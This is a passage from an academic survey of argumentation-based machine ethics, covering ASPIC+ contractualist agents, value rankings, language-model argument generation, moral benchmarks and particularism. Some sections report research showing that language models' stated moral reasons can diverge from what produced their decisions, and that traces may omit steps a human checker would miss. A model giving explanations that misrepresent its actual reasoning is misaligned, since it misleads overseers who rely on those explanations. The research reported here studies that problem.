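Marcos-Vidal and colleagues build their arguments in ASPIC+, the framework that Prakken uses to test theories of support. An argument in ASPIC+ starts from a knowledge base of axioms, which cannot be attacked, and ordinary premises, which can. Strict and defeasible rules then lead from premises to conclusions.

Every defeasible rule also has a name that can appear in other rules, so an argument can conclude that rule r₂ does not apply. This is how ASPIC+ expresses an undercut. As in the corridor, undercuts always succeed, while other attacks fail if the attacker has lower priority than its target. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues then use the grounded extension.

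They restrict what the arguments may contain so that the results fit Scanlon's theory. In general, each argument rests on a single moral reason, which records how strongly a fact promotes or violates one value for one person. The reason has a weight, which the argument inherits, and it enters the discussion only if that weight reaches a minimum set for that person and value. Each argument must end in a verdict for the action (a) or against it (¬a), and no rule may use either verdict as a premise.

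Other facts, such as whom the information is about, serve as axioms that determine who can object. If an action would physically harm one person, for example, somebody else cannot object on the basis of that harm alone. No argument within the framework can challenge these facts. If the home agent had mistaken a visitor's cigarette for the smoker's, no argument could correct the mistake, so the agent would need another system to check its facts first.

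Marcos-Vidal and colleagues draw on an earlier method that gives each person a separate framework and accepts only the arguments that appear in everyone's grounded extension. They consider this method too cautious. If a self-driving car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and scratch its paint, the pedestrian's framework and the owner's may have no verdict in common, although the owner's objection to swerving is obviously weaker. In a shared framework, the pedestrian's reason can defeat that objection.

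### The secret cigarette

In the disclosure example, a is the action of telling the partner, and s is the information about the cigarette. A weight counts only if it is at least 2.

| Value | Weight for the smoker | Weight for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The axioms state that the smoker owns the information and has not consented to its disclosure, and that the partner would receive it. Four rules apply to any person x:

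- r₁(x): owner(x), ¬receiver(x) ⇒ privacy-concern(x)
- r₂(x): privacy-concern(x), s_privacy(x) ⇒ ¬a
- r₃(x): consent(x), owner(x) ⇒ ¬r₂(x)
- r₄(x): receiver(x), s_autonomy(x) ⇒ a

The smoker owns the information and is not its receiver, so r₁ gives the smoker a privacy concern. The smoker's privacy weight of 3 is above the limit, so r₂ leads to the verdict against telling. The partner would receive the information and could use it to make better-informed choices. The partner's autonomy weight of 2 reaches the limit, so r₄ leads to the verdict in favour of telling. The smoker's autonomy weight also reaches the limit, but it produces no argument because the smoker would learn nothing from the disclosure.

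The two arguments rebut each other. The privacy argument defeats the autonomy argument because 3 is not less than 2, while the autonomy argument's attack fails because 2 is less than 3. The privacy argument is therefore in the grounded extension, and the agent does not tell the partner.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues work out only this case, which is the first row of the next table. Their definitions also determine the others.

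| Change | Effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | Privacy (3) defeats autonomy (2) | Do not tell |
| The partner's autonomy weight rises to 4 | Autonomy (4) defeats privacy (3) | Tell |
| The partner's autonomy weight rises to 3 | The arguments defeat each other | None |
| The smoker's privacy weight falls to 1 | The privacy reason is below the limit | Tell |
| The smoker consents | r₃ undercuts the privacy argument | Tell |

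Consent undercuts the smoker's privacy objection regardless of the weight on privacy. Even with a weight of 10, the objection would be defeated if the smoker agreed to the disclosure, and the partner's argument would then have no undefeated attacker.

Adding people does not have the same effect. Suppose four other residents also each have an autonomy reason of weight 2 for learning about the cigarette. The privacy argument defeats each of the five arguments separately, so the agent still says nothing. That seems acceptable for a cigarette. But Parfit's problem would arise if one person's life were set against five other people's lives and each life had the same weight. The argument for the one and the arguments for the five would defeat each other, and the framework would give no verdict.

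### Who sets the weights

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that people could manipulate the weights to control which attacks succeed, because the weights come directly from people's preferences. The partner could get the result in the second row of the table by claiming an autonomy weight of 4, and the smoker would then have a reason to claim 5. If the scale had a maximum, both would end up claiming it, their arguments would defeat each other, and the agent would have no verdict, even though honest weights would have given it one.

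People can easily exaggerate here, partly because the framework lets each person decide how much a reason weighs. This also fits badly with Scanlon's requirement that reasons be generic. Darwall recounts in *Contractualism, Root and Branch* that Scanlon argued as early as 1975 for an objective criterion of well-being rather than pleasure or preference satisfaction. In his later contractualism, people's grounds for rejecting a principle depend on how it affects their interests. A very secretive person may care more than most about a hidden cigarette, but this doesn't strengthen the objection available to anyone in that position.

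A designer could meet both concerns by attaching weights to people's positions in a situation. Everyone whose minor health habits an agent might reveal would then have the same privacy weight, and nobody could raise theirs by feeling more strongly or claiming to. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that in most practical cases designers will set the weights or systems will infer them from context. Under this approach, residents could not manipulate the result, but they would also lose control over it, so they would need some way to challenge a weight they thought was wrong.

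As Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge, the connection between the weights and Scanlon's test is also informal. They don't specify how strong an argument must be before it becomes unreasonable to reject a principle. Setting a threshold would not be enough, because Scanlon's test applies to principles, while the weights describe a single disclosure. Keeping quiet about one cigarette may do the partner little harm. A principle that home agents keep such secrets would apply to many households for years, and might leave people unable to trust what the agent tells them. The partner's objection to that principle could have a weight much higher than 2.

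The framework considers only one action at a time, so it also does not account for harms that build up. If the agent says nothing about thirty cigarettes, each decision may be correct according to the weights even though the partner would object strongly to the whole pattern. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues list sequences of actions as future work, along with dialogue. The framework currently gives a single verdict, so the partner can't reply that they have asthma, and the smoker can't answer by promising to smoke outside. A designer would have to anticipate such points and include them from the start, since the framework does not identify missing values. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues suggest that a language model could supply the relevant arguments for each situation.

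### When neither side prevails

If honest weights for the smoker and the partner are both 3, the grounded extension contains neither verdict, and Marcos-Vidal and colleagues give no rule for breaking the tie. The agent still has to do something, and saying nothing amounts to siding with the smoker.

Jiminy would break the tie with a rule about who takes precedence, perhaps that an adult outranks the rest of the household on information about that adult's own habits. The agent would then keep quiet, whatever the weights. But it would also keep quiet about a dangerous habit, such as smoking beside an oxygen cylinder, unless someone had written another rule for it. Weights handle this case more easily, because the danger gives the partner a stronger reason without anyone changing the rules. A ranking of people is harder to manipulate through exaggerated claims, though.

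Whoever writes Jiminy's context rules decides how ties are broken. Liao and colleagues take these rules as given and say only that their source depends on the application. Even with the rules, Jiminy can be left with several conflicting options, or with none. Liao and colleagues suggest that it could then let the device choose freely or give it a set of recommendations without a dilemma, but they do not settle which. They also mention giving users a switch to turn Jiminy off, which would give a user the final say over the law and the manufacturer, regardless of the context rules.

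The 2019 version breaks ties by ranking values, so the question of authority becomes who chooses the ranking. In its example, a smart home detects that a teenager has been smoking marijuana for recreation and must decide whether to do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the parents and call the police. Of the two preferred extensions, one supports calling the police and promotes legality and health, while the other opposes it and promotes responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good service to customers and health. Legality ranks highest and health lowest.

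Liao and colleagues consider two ways of comparing these sets of values. Under the "democratic" principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other, it has one that ranks at least as high. Legality ranks at least as high as every other value, so the home calls the police. Under the "elitist" principle, one set is at least as good as another if all its values rank at least as high as some value in the other. Both sets contain health, the lowest value, so each is at least as good as the other and the tie remains. Whether the home reports the child to the police therefore depends on which principle is used.

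Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to provide the order of values when they approve a system for sale, though users might set it for less critical devices. They also suggest that people may need another layer of argument to decide the order. This would let people challenge the order, but arguments in the new layer could also tie.

Alcaraz uses a fixed order of stakeholders and adds a default. In his system, a judging component checks after each action whether the agent has broken a norm. The stakeholders' arguments concern whether circumstances have defeated the norm, and a breach counts as a violation only if they haven't. This is the reverse of MAPEC, where the violation itself is the counterargument. If the norm and an exception attack each other, the norm wins if one of the stakeholders behind it outranks everyone behind the exception, and vice versa. If the highest-ranking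 stakeholder considers both relevant, the order can't settle the conflict, so by default the component rejects the norm and finds no violation.

This default would work badly for the home agent. If a norm against revealing secrets were tied with an exception for the partner's autonomy, the norm would lapse and the agent could tell the partner without penalty. Because the agent can speak later but cannot undo a disclosure, it has good reason to keep quiet for the moment. This does not justify indefinite silence, which would settle the dispute in the smoker's favour even though the arguments were tied.

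The agent can use the delay to speak to the smoker. Under r₃, the smoker's consent would defeat the privacy argument and end the tie, and the smoker might prefer to tell the partner in person. If the smoker refuses, the agent still has no verdict, and its designer has to decide how long it may keep the secret while the arguments are tied.

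## Moral arguments found or written by language models

In the models described so far, people wrote the arguments or the rules that generate them. A language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of text, could supply some of what designers miss. It could look for arguments in existing documents, such as a hospital's policy on falls, or write new ones for the current situation.

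### Templates for moral arguments

A program that searches a text for arguments needs a description of the parts to look for. Green and Crotts (2020) provide templates for judging what machines do in war and in medicine in *Argument Schemes for AI Ethics Education*. They apply the medical template to a version of the insulin case in which a robot, Halbot, breaks into Carla's house and takes her insulin for Hal.

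| Premise | What it requires of the action | Halbot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | It aims to promote the patient's health | For: Hal survives |
| Nonmaleficence | It does not harm the patient without justification | Against: Carla may not get more insulin in time |
| Justice | It promotes fair access to healthcare | For: Hal deserves equal access to insulin |
| Respect for autonomy | It leaves a competent patient free to decide | Against: Carla gave no permission |
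| Privacy | It does not violate the patient's privacy | Not discussed |
| Right intention | It has no covert goal | Not discussed |
| Ethical justification | It has an explanation that takes account of the other premises | The benefits outweigh the harms |

The premises don't all have to hold. Some can count for the action and others against it, and the conclusion is that the action is or isn't acceptable "to some degree". The weighing therefore happens in the last premise, but the template doesn't specify how to do it. Green and Crotts suggest filling in that premise with a rule like those that Anderson and Anderson's program learned from ethicists, or with a student's own reasons. They don't say how to compute a degree of acceptability.

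A program that filled in the template literally would miss both objections to Halbot's action, because the premises about harm and autonomy concern the patient. If Hal is the patient, Halbot neither harms him nor overrides his decisions. Green and Crotts apply these premises to Carla because they can see that she matters. They designed the templates for teaching and have tried out only their diagram-drawing tool, with five students.

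### Finding arguments in text

People find it hard to label the arguments in real debates consistently. *EthiX* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) contains 686 arguments from 22 ethical debates on the website Kialo, on subjects such as abortion, euthanasia and veganism. The arguments are sorted into eight general schemes, including argument from example, from values and from expert opinion. A second person labelled the arguments from three of the debates and agreed moderately with the original labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.523, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

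People left the conclusion unstated in 52 per cent of cases, as in "Access to legal abortion improves the health and safety of pregnant people." A program then has to infer the conclusion from the debate, and if it gets this wrong, it will probably also be wrong about which other arguments this one attacks.

An argument can also fit more than one scheme. Someone in the abortion debate wrote that the war on drugs shows that prohibition doesn't work. If this is an argument from example, an opponent can ask whether drugs are typical of the things governments prohibit. If it is an argument from analogy, the opponent can ask whether drugs and abortion are similar enough for the comparison to hold. The scheme a program assigns to an argument therefore affects which counterarguments it looks for.

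The best of six models that Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues trained for this task reached an F1 score of 0.63, compared with 0.08 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. The best score on debates outside the training data was 0.52. These were small models of an older type, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. People also disagree about the labels, which would remain a problem even with better models.

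*ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) uses language models to extract the components of engineering-ethics cases instead of whole arguments. It finds nine kinds of component: roles, principles, obligations, states, resources, actions, events, capabilities and constraints. States and events can serve as an argument's data, and principles and obligations as its warrants. An ontology, a formal set of precisely defined concepts, restricts what the models may output. The system also retrieves similar earlier cases, which could provide the backing that the eldercare robot lacked.

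The ontology can ensure that an extracted obligation has the right form, but not that the engineer in the story had it. Logical checks have the same limitation. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the language model Gemma-4 31B extracts ethical dilemmas from a text and translates the competing duties into formulas for Z3, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true. The prompt includes the instruction that the duties "SHOULD be mutually exclusive when possible". A model following it could reduce Hal's dilemma to taking the insulin or leaving it. Z3 would correctly find that he can't do both, but the formulas would leave out the option of taking it and compensating Carla.

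### From written arguments to a verdict

In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) let a language model write the arguments but use a formula to reach the verdict. The model writes one argument supporting a claim and one attacking it, and can then do the same for each of those arguments. It then gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1 for how convincing and accurate it is, and the formula combines these scores.

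The result is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩, which adds base scores, τ, to the arguments, attacks and supports of a bipolar framework. The final strength σ of an argument depends on its base score and on the final strengths of its attackers and supporters:

v⁻ = 1 − Π(1 − σ(x)), for every attacker x

v⁺ = 1 − Π(1 − σ(y)), for every supporter y

σ = τ + (1 − τ)(v⁺ − v⁻) if v⁺ ≥ v⁻

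σ = τ − τ(v⁻ − v⁺) if v⁻ > v⁺

Here Π means the product of the terms, v⁺ is 0 if there are no supporters, and v⁻ is 0 if there are no attackers. Freedman and colleagues count a claim as true if its final strength is above 0.5.

Suppose the claim is that the home agent should tell the partner about the cigarette. The model writes a supporting argument based on the partner's autonomy, which it scores at 0.6, and an attacking argument based on the smoker's privacy, which it scores at 0.8. These scores are invented. The claim starts at a neutral 0.5.

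| Change | v⁺ | v⁻ | Final strength of the claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 | Do not tell |
| An argument of 0.9 that the smoker has consented attacks the privacy argument | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.76 | Tell |
| The model writes the autonomy argument twice, in different words | 0.84 | 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52 | Tell |
| The claim starts at 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.72 | Tell |

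The second row shows a gradual form of reinstatement. Consent reduces the privacy argument from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08, so the autonomy argument prevails.

The third row is a reason for caution because repeating an argument reverses the verdict without adding a new reason. Freedman and colleagues' tests avoid this problem because each argument has at most one supporter and one attacker, though their definitions allow more. The same arithmetic also adds up the interests of different people, which Scanlon's theory does not allow. If five residents each had an autonomy argument of 0.6, v⁺ would be 0.99 and the agent would tell them all.

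In the last row, the arguments favour silence but the agent tells the partner, because the claim started with a high score. Freedman and colleagues test versions with a neutral starting score and versions in which the model estimates it. Their example is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, which has a supporting argument of 0.85, an attacking argument of 0.70 and a final strength of 0.75. With a neutral starting score, the formula gives only 0.575. The claim would have to start at about 0.71 to reach 0.75, so most of the confidence would come from an estimate that no argument explains.

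People can contest the result by changing a score or adding an argument. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, a user spots a fallacy in an attacking argument and lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which corrects the verdict from false to true. They prove that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never weakens the claim. But lowering an attacker's score may have no effect, because v⁻ is 1 whenever another attacker has a strength of 1.

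The framework also treats each argument as a single block of text, without separating its data from its warrant. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) use a prompt that could help. It has a model turn a moral value into a precept for a given scenario, worded generally enough to apply to other situations. If the home agent stated its precept about privacy separately, the partner could accept that the smoker wanted secrecy but dispute the precept.

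### Tests of the computed verdicts

Freedman and colleagues tested their method on 1,500 claims, half of them true, from three sets of questions. The next table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for two of their models when each model wrote one argument for and one against each claim.

| Model and type of claim | Asking the model directly | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, estimated start |
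|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 78 | 74 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini, questions needing several steps | 77 | 66 | 74 |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 74 | 62 | 71 |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 85 | 74 | 83 |

Using the arguments alone does worse than asking the model directly. Adding the model's own estimate of the claim recovers most of the difference and sometimes more, but it brings back the unexplained judgement that the arguments were supposed to replace.

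Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*. They used 2,186 questions about the outcomes of debates, such as whether a reply changed someone's mind or which side won a US Supreme Court case. The model answered 74.38 per cent correctly when asked directly. Using Freedman and colleagues' method with a neutral start, it answered 65.69 per cent correctly with one level of arguments and 64.64 per cent with two.

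Han and colleagues' own method did better and was right 78.41 per cent of the time. It writes arguments from the point of view of each speaker in the debate, scores the arguments separately from their links, and takes the starting score from a second model that specialises in choosing between options. But that second model was right 76.99 per cent of the time without arguments, so the arguments added less than one and a half points. When the second model was at least 80 per cent confident, adding the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

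The formula itself improved accuracy. When Han and colleagues gave a language model the same arguments, scores and starting estimate and let it decide, accuracy was lower, at 75.07 per cent. A designer who already has the arguments therefore has some reason to compute the verdict with a formula instead of asking a model to decide.

None of these tests measures whether a moral verdict is right. Some of the debates are about ethics, such as one on whether to accept performance-enhancing drugs in sport, but the answer counted as correct is the side that won over more of the audience, in that case the side in favour. A persuasive speaker can win over an audience with a bad argument. *MArgE* (2025), which combines arguments from several language models, is also a method for verifying claims. There appears to be no test of such computed verdicts on moral questions, and one would be harder to design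 because it would need an answer key that people with different moral views could accept.

### Grading the reasoning

A benchmark can avoid the need for an answer key by grading the reasoning and accepting more than one conclusion. *MoReBench* (2025) does this with 1,000 moral scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by experts in moral philosophy. A criterion might be that the reasoning identifies a particular person's interests or explains a trade-off. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, with negative weights for things a good answer should avoid. A language model checks which criteria a response meets.

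The researchers tested whether the criteria favoured one conclusion by having experts write good arguments for opposite answers to 30 dilemmas. The average scores for the two sides, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ statistically significantly. Good arguments for telling the partner and for keeping quiet can therefore score similarly on the benchmark.

The next table shows the percentage of criteria that four models from 2025 satisfied in their reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its answer.

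| Model | Identifying considerations | Integrating them logically | Avoiding harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 65.1 | 83.9 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 55.9 | 51.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 43.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 26.9 | 79.7 |

These models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at explaining how competing considerations fit together, which an argumentation framework is meant to make explicit. Performance in mathematics and programming tests did not predict the scores. In a separate test of reasoning within a given moral theory, scores for Scanlon's contractualism ranged from 41.3 to 72 per cent, so the choice of model could matter a good deal in writing arguments for the contractualist home agent.

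Comparing the models needs care, because companies often release only summaries of their models' traces, and a summary can omit steps from the full trace. Within several model families, smaller models also scored higher than larger ones. *MoReBench* suggests that larger models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If so, a low score may reflect an incomplete trace, and a person who reads the trace to check a decision will miss the unwritten steps.

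Other ways of grading also have weaknesses. In *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025), models matched the wording and structure of experts' analyses better than a human comparison group did, but were less nuanced than the experts. A measure based on wording would therefore have ranked the models too high. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) looks for "early commitment", or reaching a verdict in the first third of the analysis before adequately examining the other side. Checking for this could reveal reasoning that only defends a conclusion already reached. Freedman and colleagues' method makes this fault less likely because the model has to look for an argument on each side before the formula gives a verdict.

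### Whether stated reasons produce the decision

A model can write a good argument that has nothing to do with why it gave its answer. In an exercise from *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024), one model chooses between two options in a moral scenario, and the researchers instruct a second model to defend the other option firmly. The second model may give excellent reasons, but it took that side because of the instruction.

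In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues compared the moral reasons that 13 language models gave with the actions the models chose. They collected more than 600 responses to six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a case about stolen food. Another language model classified the responses by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following rules, to appealing to universal principles. About 86 per cent of the responses fell in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20 per cent for human adults.

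Overall, the stage of the reasoning was strongly associated with the stage of the chosen action (Cramér's V = 0.61, where 1 is a perfect association). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often used high principles to justify actions that fitted lower stages. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral decoupling". They suspect that training has taught models the vocabulary of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself.

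The evidence for that suspicion is limited. Kohlberg classified people's reasons, not their choices, and the same choice can have very different reasons, as when someone refuses to steal food out of fear of the police or out of respect for the owner's rights. Assigning a stage to an action is therefore doubtful, and a mismatch between a model's stated reasons and its action may result from how the action was classified. A match doesn't prove much either, because a model could choose an action for one reason and then write a different reason that suits it.

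*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a score for "faithfulness", the usual term for whether stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. A language model judges whether each switch between ethical frameworks, for example from duties to consequences, is logically justified. This measures the text's coherence, but an invented explanation can also be coherent, so the score can't show that the stated reasons produced the decision.

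A better test would change the story or the stated reason and check whether the verdict changes. For example, researchers could add an irrelevant detail to the story about the cigarette, such as the smoker's job. If the verdict changed and the model still cited only privacy, its explanation would have left out a cause of the decision. Neither *MoReBench* nor Kasat and colleagues run tests of this kind. Kasat and colleagues cite research on reasoning outside ethics, in which Turpin and others showed in 2023 that a model's explanation can misrepresent the causes of its answer. Chen and others extended this finding in 2025 to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

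### What a computed verdict leaves to the model

Freedman and colleagues' method avoids this problem at its last step, where a known formula calculates the verdict from the arguments and their scores. Anyone can repeat the calculation and see what would have changed the verdict. But the model still chooses the arguments, their scores and, in some versions, the claim's starting score. The smoker's job could, for example, lead the model to raise the privacy score from 0.5 to 0.8. The calculation would still be correct, and the job's influence would not appear in the record.

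A designer can test for this by changing details that should make no difference and having the model score the same arguments again. A neutral starting score also removes one place where an unexplained judgement can enter. It made the verdicts less accurate in the factual tests, but no comparable figures show whether the estimated score would improve verdicts on moral questions.

Even with a neutral start, the designer has to decide how to handle ties. Suppose the privacy and autonomy arguments both score 0.7, so the claim that the agent should tell the partner stays at exactly 0.5. Freedman and colleagues accept a claim only above 0.5, so the agent would keep quiet. Han and colleagues accept it from 0.5 upwards, so the agent would reveal the secret. If the claim were instead that the agent should keep quiet, each rule would give the opposite result. A designer could avoid this by having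 the agent ask a person instead of giving a verdict when the score is between, say, 0.45 and 0.55. The agent would then also ask a person in the case where the model wrote the autonomy argument twice, since the claim reached only 0.52.

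## Where moral judgement enters, and what argument structure leaves out

A home agent that asks a person whenever its score is close to 0.5 leaves the moral judgement in those cases to that person. The other models also rely on moral judgements from outside the calculation, but it is harder to see where those judgements enter.

| Model | What counts as an argument | What a violation is | How time and context enter | Who supplies priorities or weights | What researchers have shown |
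|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPEC | Data and a warrant leading to an ethical principle | A counterargument | A date and a context on each act | The people planning the system | Definitions and a procedure, no algorithm or experiment |
| Unmanned aircraft | None: the agent compares labelled plans | A label that counts against a plan | A separate ranking for each phase of flight | The designers | Model checking of the choice between plans |
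| Insulin case | A reason to act, with its circumstances, goal and value | An act that may turn out to be justified | States of the world and steps between them | The audience, by ranking values | Proofs about the framework, worked examples |
| Eldercare robot | A derivation of an action, or of one action's superiority, from scores | A negative score on a duty | New scores when the robot perceives a change | Ethicists, through a learned principle | Proof that the arguments match the ordering, which ran on a real robot |
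| Two-weight balancing | A whole option | Choosing an impermissible option | Weights can differ in each comparison | Whoever assigns the weights | Proof of a match with Tucker's tournament |
| Jiminy | Facts and stakeholders' norms leading to a duty or permission | A fact that contradicts a duty | Rules on who prevails in which circumstances | Whoever writes those rules | Worked examples |
| Contractualist home agent | One person's moral reason for or against an act | A weighted reason against the act | One act at a time | The people affected, or designers | One worked example |
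| Language-model arguments | A block of text | No separate category | Whatever the text mentions | The language model | Accuracy on facts and debates, not on moral verdicts |

Most of the proofs in the last column concern the step from inputs to outputs. Anderson and Anderson came closest to testing the verdicts themselves when they compared their system's verdicts with those of ethicists, who mostly agreed with it. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of the field, found no agreed way to validate such systems. Researchers often test a system on a dilemma instead and count it as a success if it resolves the dilemma in a particular way, which measures its agreement with whoever chose that answer.

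### The conflict at 10:02

At 10:02 the delivery robot can carry on to the ward (argument A) or stop for the unattended visitor (argument B). The attacks between A and B leave both choices defensible, so each model needs something beyond the attacks to decide between them.

In MAPEC, with its ordering repaired, the deciding moral judgement is the planners' ranking of helping above delivering. In the value-based model, it is the audience's ranking of values, together with an earlier decision about which value each argument promotes. If someone describes late gloves as a danger to patients, A promotes safety just as B does, and the ranking can no longer decide between them. In Verheij's case model, the designer ranks the case where the robot stops and arrives late above the one where it drives past, and that ranking is very nearly the verdict itself. In the aircraft's method, the deciding judgement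 is whether a designer has made a person on the floor a trigger for ethical reasoning.

Other models depend on numerical scores. Suppose the eldercare robot's decision tree scores stopping at −1 for honouring commitments and 1 for minimising harm, and carrying on at −1 for minimising harm, with the other duties equal. Clause u₇ lets a reduction in harm justify losing one point on commitments, but not two. If carrying on scores 0 for commitments, the robot prefers stopping under u₇. If it scores 1, u₇ no longer justifies stopping, and the robot would need another clause to prefer it. One point for punctuality can therefore change the robot's choice even when everything it knows about the visitor stays the same.

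In Tucker's burning building example, a promise has a justifying weight of 25 and the rescue has a requiring weight of 100. Under these weights, carrying on is impermissible. The contractualist agent would compare the visitor's reason with that of the nurse waiting for gloves. If a language model scored the case for stopping at 0.9 and the case against at 0.4, the claim that the robot should stop would have a final score of 0.75. If the two scores were swapped, the final score would be 0.25.

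Jiminy needs a rule about whose norms prevail when someone has fallen. Someone must also have listed visitors as stakeholders or given the hospital a norm about helping them. If neither was done, Jiminy cannot build argument B and finds no conflict.

In all these models, a person or a language model makes the decisive moral judgement before the calculation of which arguments to accept begins. The argument structure then determines which action follows from that judgement. It can also show that a disputed judgement does not affect the conclusion. For example, audiences that rank life and property differently still agree that Hal may take Carla's insulin only if he replaces it, and the delivery robot should tell the dispatcher it is busy whether it follows A or B.

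Sometimes, however, the structure adds a judgement that nobody meant to make. In the insulin case, an impartial Hal had to let himself die because a critical question produced an attack in only one direction. In a case about secrets, a language model reversed the verdict by writing the same argument twice.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues say that the moral content of their contractualist theory lies only in its ordinary premises, which state how strongly a fact bears on a person's values, and not in its axioms or strict rules. But their example also contains a defeasible rule under which the smoker's consent cancels the privacy objection, however much weight the objection has. That rule expresses a moral view about consent, and a designer who changed it could change the verdict without changing any premise. Anyone checking an agent's morality therefore has to read the rules and the attack relation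 as well as the weights.

### Reasons that change sides

Moral particularists such as Jonathan Dancy object to the warrants themselves, because they hold that a consideration can favour an act in one case and count against it in another. A person on the floor is usually a reason for the robot to stop. But if a physiotherapist has asked a patient to practise getting up alone, the same fact is a reason to keep away. Lowering the warrant's priority would not fix this, because the fact now counts against stopping.

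*Particular Reasons* (Berker, 2007) distinguishes two things that particularists think nobody can spell out in finite terms: when a feature of a situation gives rise to a reason, and how the reasons in a situation combine. If they are right about either, no finite set of warrants and priorities can be complete.

The philosopher John Horty has an answer that suits argumentation well. He represents a reason as a default rule, X → Y, which licenses Y given X unless something interferes. A default theory consists of facts W, a set of defaults D and an order < in which δ < δ′ means that δ′ has higher priority. The reasoner relies on a subset S of the defaults, called a scenario. In the basic version, a default belongs in S if it passes three tests:

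- It is triggered: its premise follows from W and the conclusions of the defaults in S.
- It is not conflicted: W and those conclusions do not imply the opposite of its own conclusion.
- It is not defeated: no triggered default of higher priority supports the opposite conclusion.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) builds this theory into an agent that learns from rewards, so that the agent can weigh competing obligations.

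Horty (2007), in *Reasons as Defaults*, adds defaults that exclude other defaults, and applies the result to Dancy's argument. The physiotherapy case then needs three rules:

- δ₁: if someone is on the floor, stop and help.
- δ₂: if that person is practising getting up, exclude δ₁.
- δ₃: if someone is on the floor and practising, keep away.

On an ordinary day only δ₁ is triggered. During the exercise, δ₂ removes δ₁, and δ₃ supplies a reason on the other side. The significance of the floor changes with the context, as Dancy says it can, but every rule involved is general. So the context-dependence of reasons does not show that morality has no principles.

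Dancy could reply that there will always be more exceptions. The patient may be practising but in pain, or in pain and determined to finish. Horty's system can accept a new exception at any time, and it derives the priorities among defaults by default reasoning too, so people can dispute them in the same way. But somebody has to supply the new rule, and at 10:02 the robot has only the rules it was already given. Even if every moral truth followed from a finite list of principles, the robot's designers might not have written them all down. Nallur makes a related complaint about rule-based machines, whose designers must choose in advance which rules to leave out.

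If any fact can be a reason in some context, as particularism holds, there seems to be no deep difference between pain and the colour of someone's shoelaces. Some particularists respond that pain is a default reason, one that counts unless something interferes. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Turning on Default Reasons* that most ways of distinguishing default reasons from other reasons are either implausible or too weak to help. Vayrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, considers the proposal that default reasons rest on expectations about what is normal, and concludes that they cannot uniquely support particularism. A designer who writes "generally, stop for people on the floor" therefore does not have to take a side on particularism.

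How an agent should acquire such rules is a harder question in practice. Thomason (2012), reviewing Horty's later book *Reasons as Defaults*, points out that legislators can draft the defaults in a body of regulations but individuals have to learn theirs. He doubts that anyone has a good account of how they do it, because it is unclear what separates evidence against a default from an exception to it. Suppose the robot stops for five people in a row and all five turn out to be practising. It could abandon δ₁, or keep δ₁ and add δ₂. The five cases are consistent with both responses, but if the robot abandoned δ₁, it would later drive past someone who had fallen.

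### Learning from earlier cases

A designer who cannot write good rules might instead give the agent a collection of judged cases. Researchers have mostly studied this method in law, where earlier decisions bind later courts. In one widely used model, a decided case consists of its facts, the winning side and the court's reason. By deciding the case, the court ranks that reason above the losing side's reasons, and later courts must not reverse the ranking.

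Suppose a hospital committee treated its reviews as precedents of this kind and decided that the robot was right to stop for an unattended visitor while carrying gloves. If the same facts came up again, the robot would have to stop. If it were carrying blood for an operation, the earlier decision would not determine whether it should stop, because the committee had never ranked the visitor's need against an urgent delivery.

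The theory normally assumes that the precedents are consistent with one another. A more general version drops that assumption. In *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents*, Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh (2025) try to explain that version's results through arguments.

*Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics* (2026) presents a model that starts from the view that moral precedents inform defeasible arguments rather than impose strict constraints. Its calculus generates presumptive arguments from precedents, and Dung's methods determine which to accept. On this approach, the committee's decision about the gloves would be a good reason to stop next time, but someone could still argue against stopping on the same facts.

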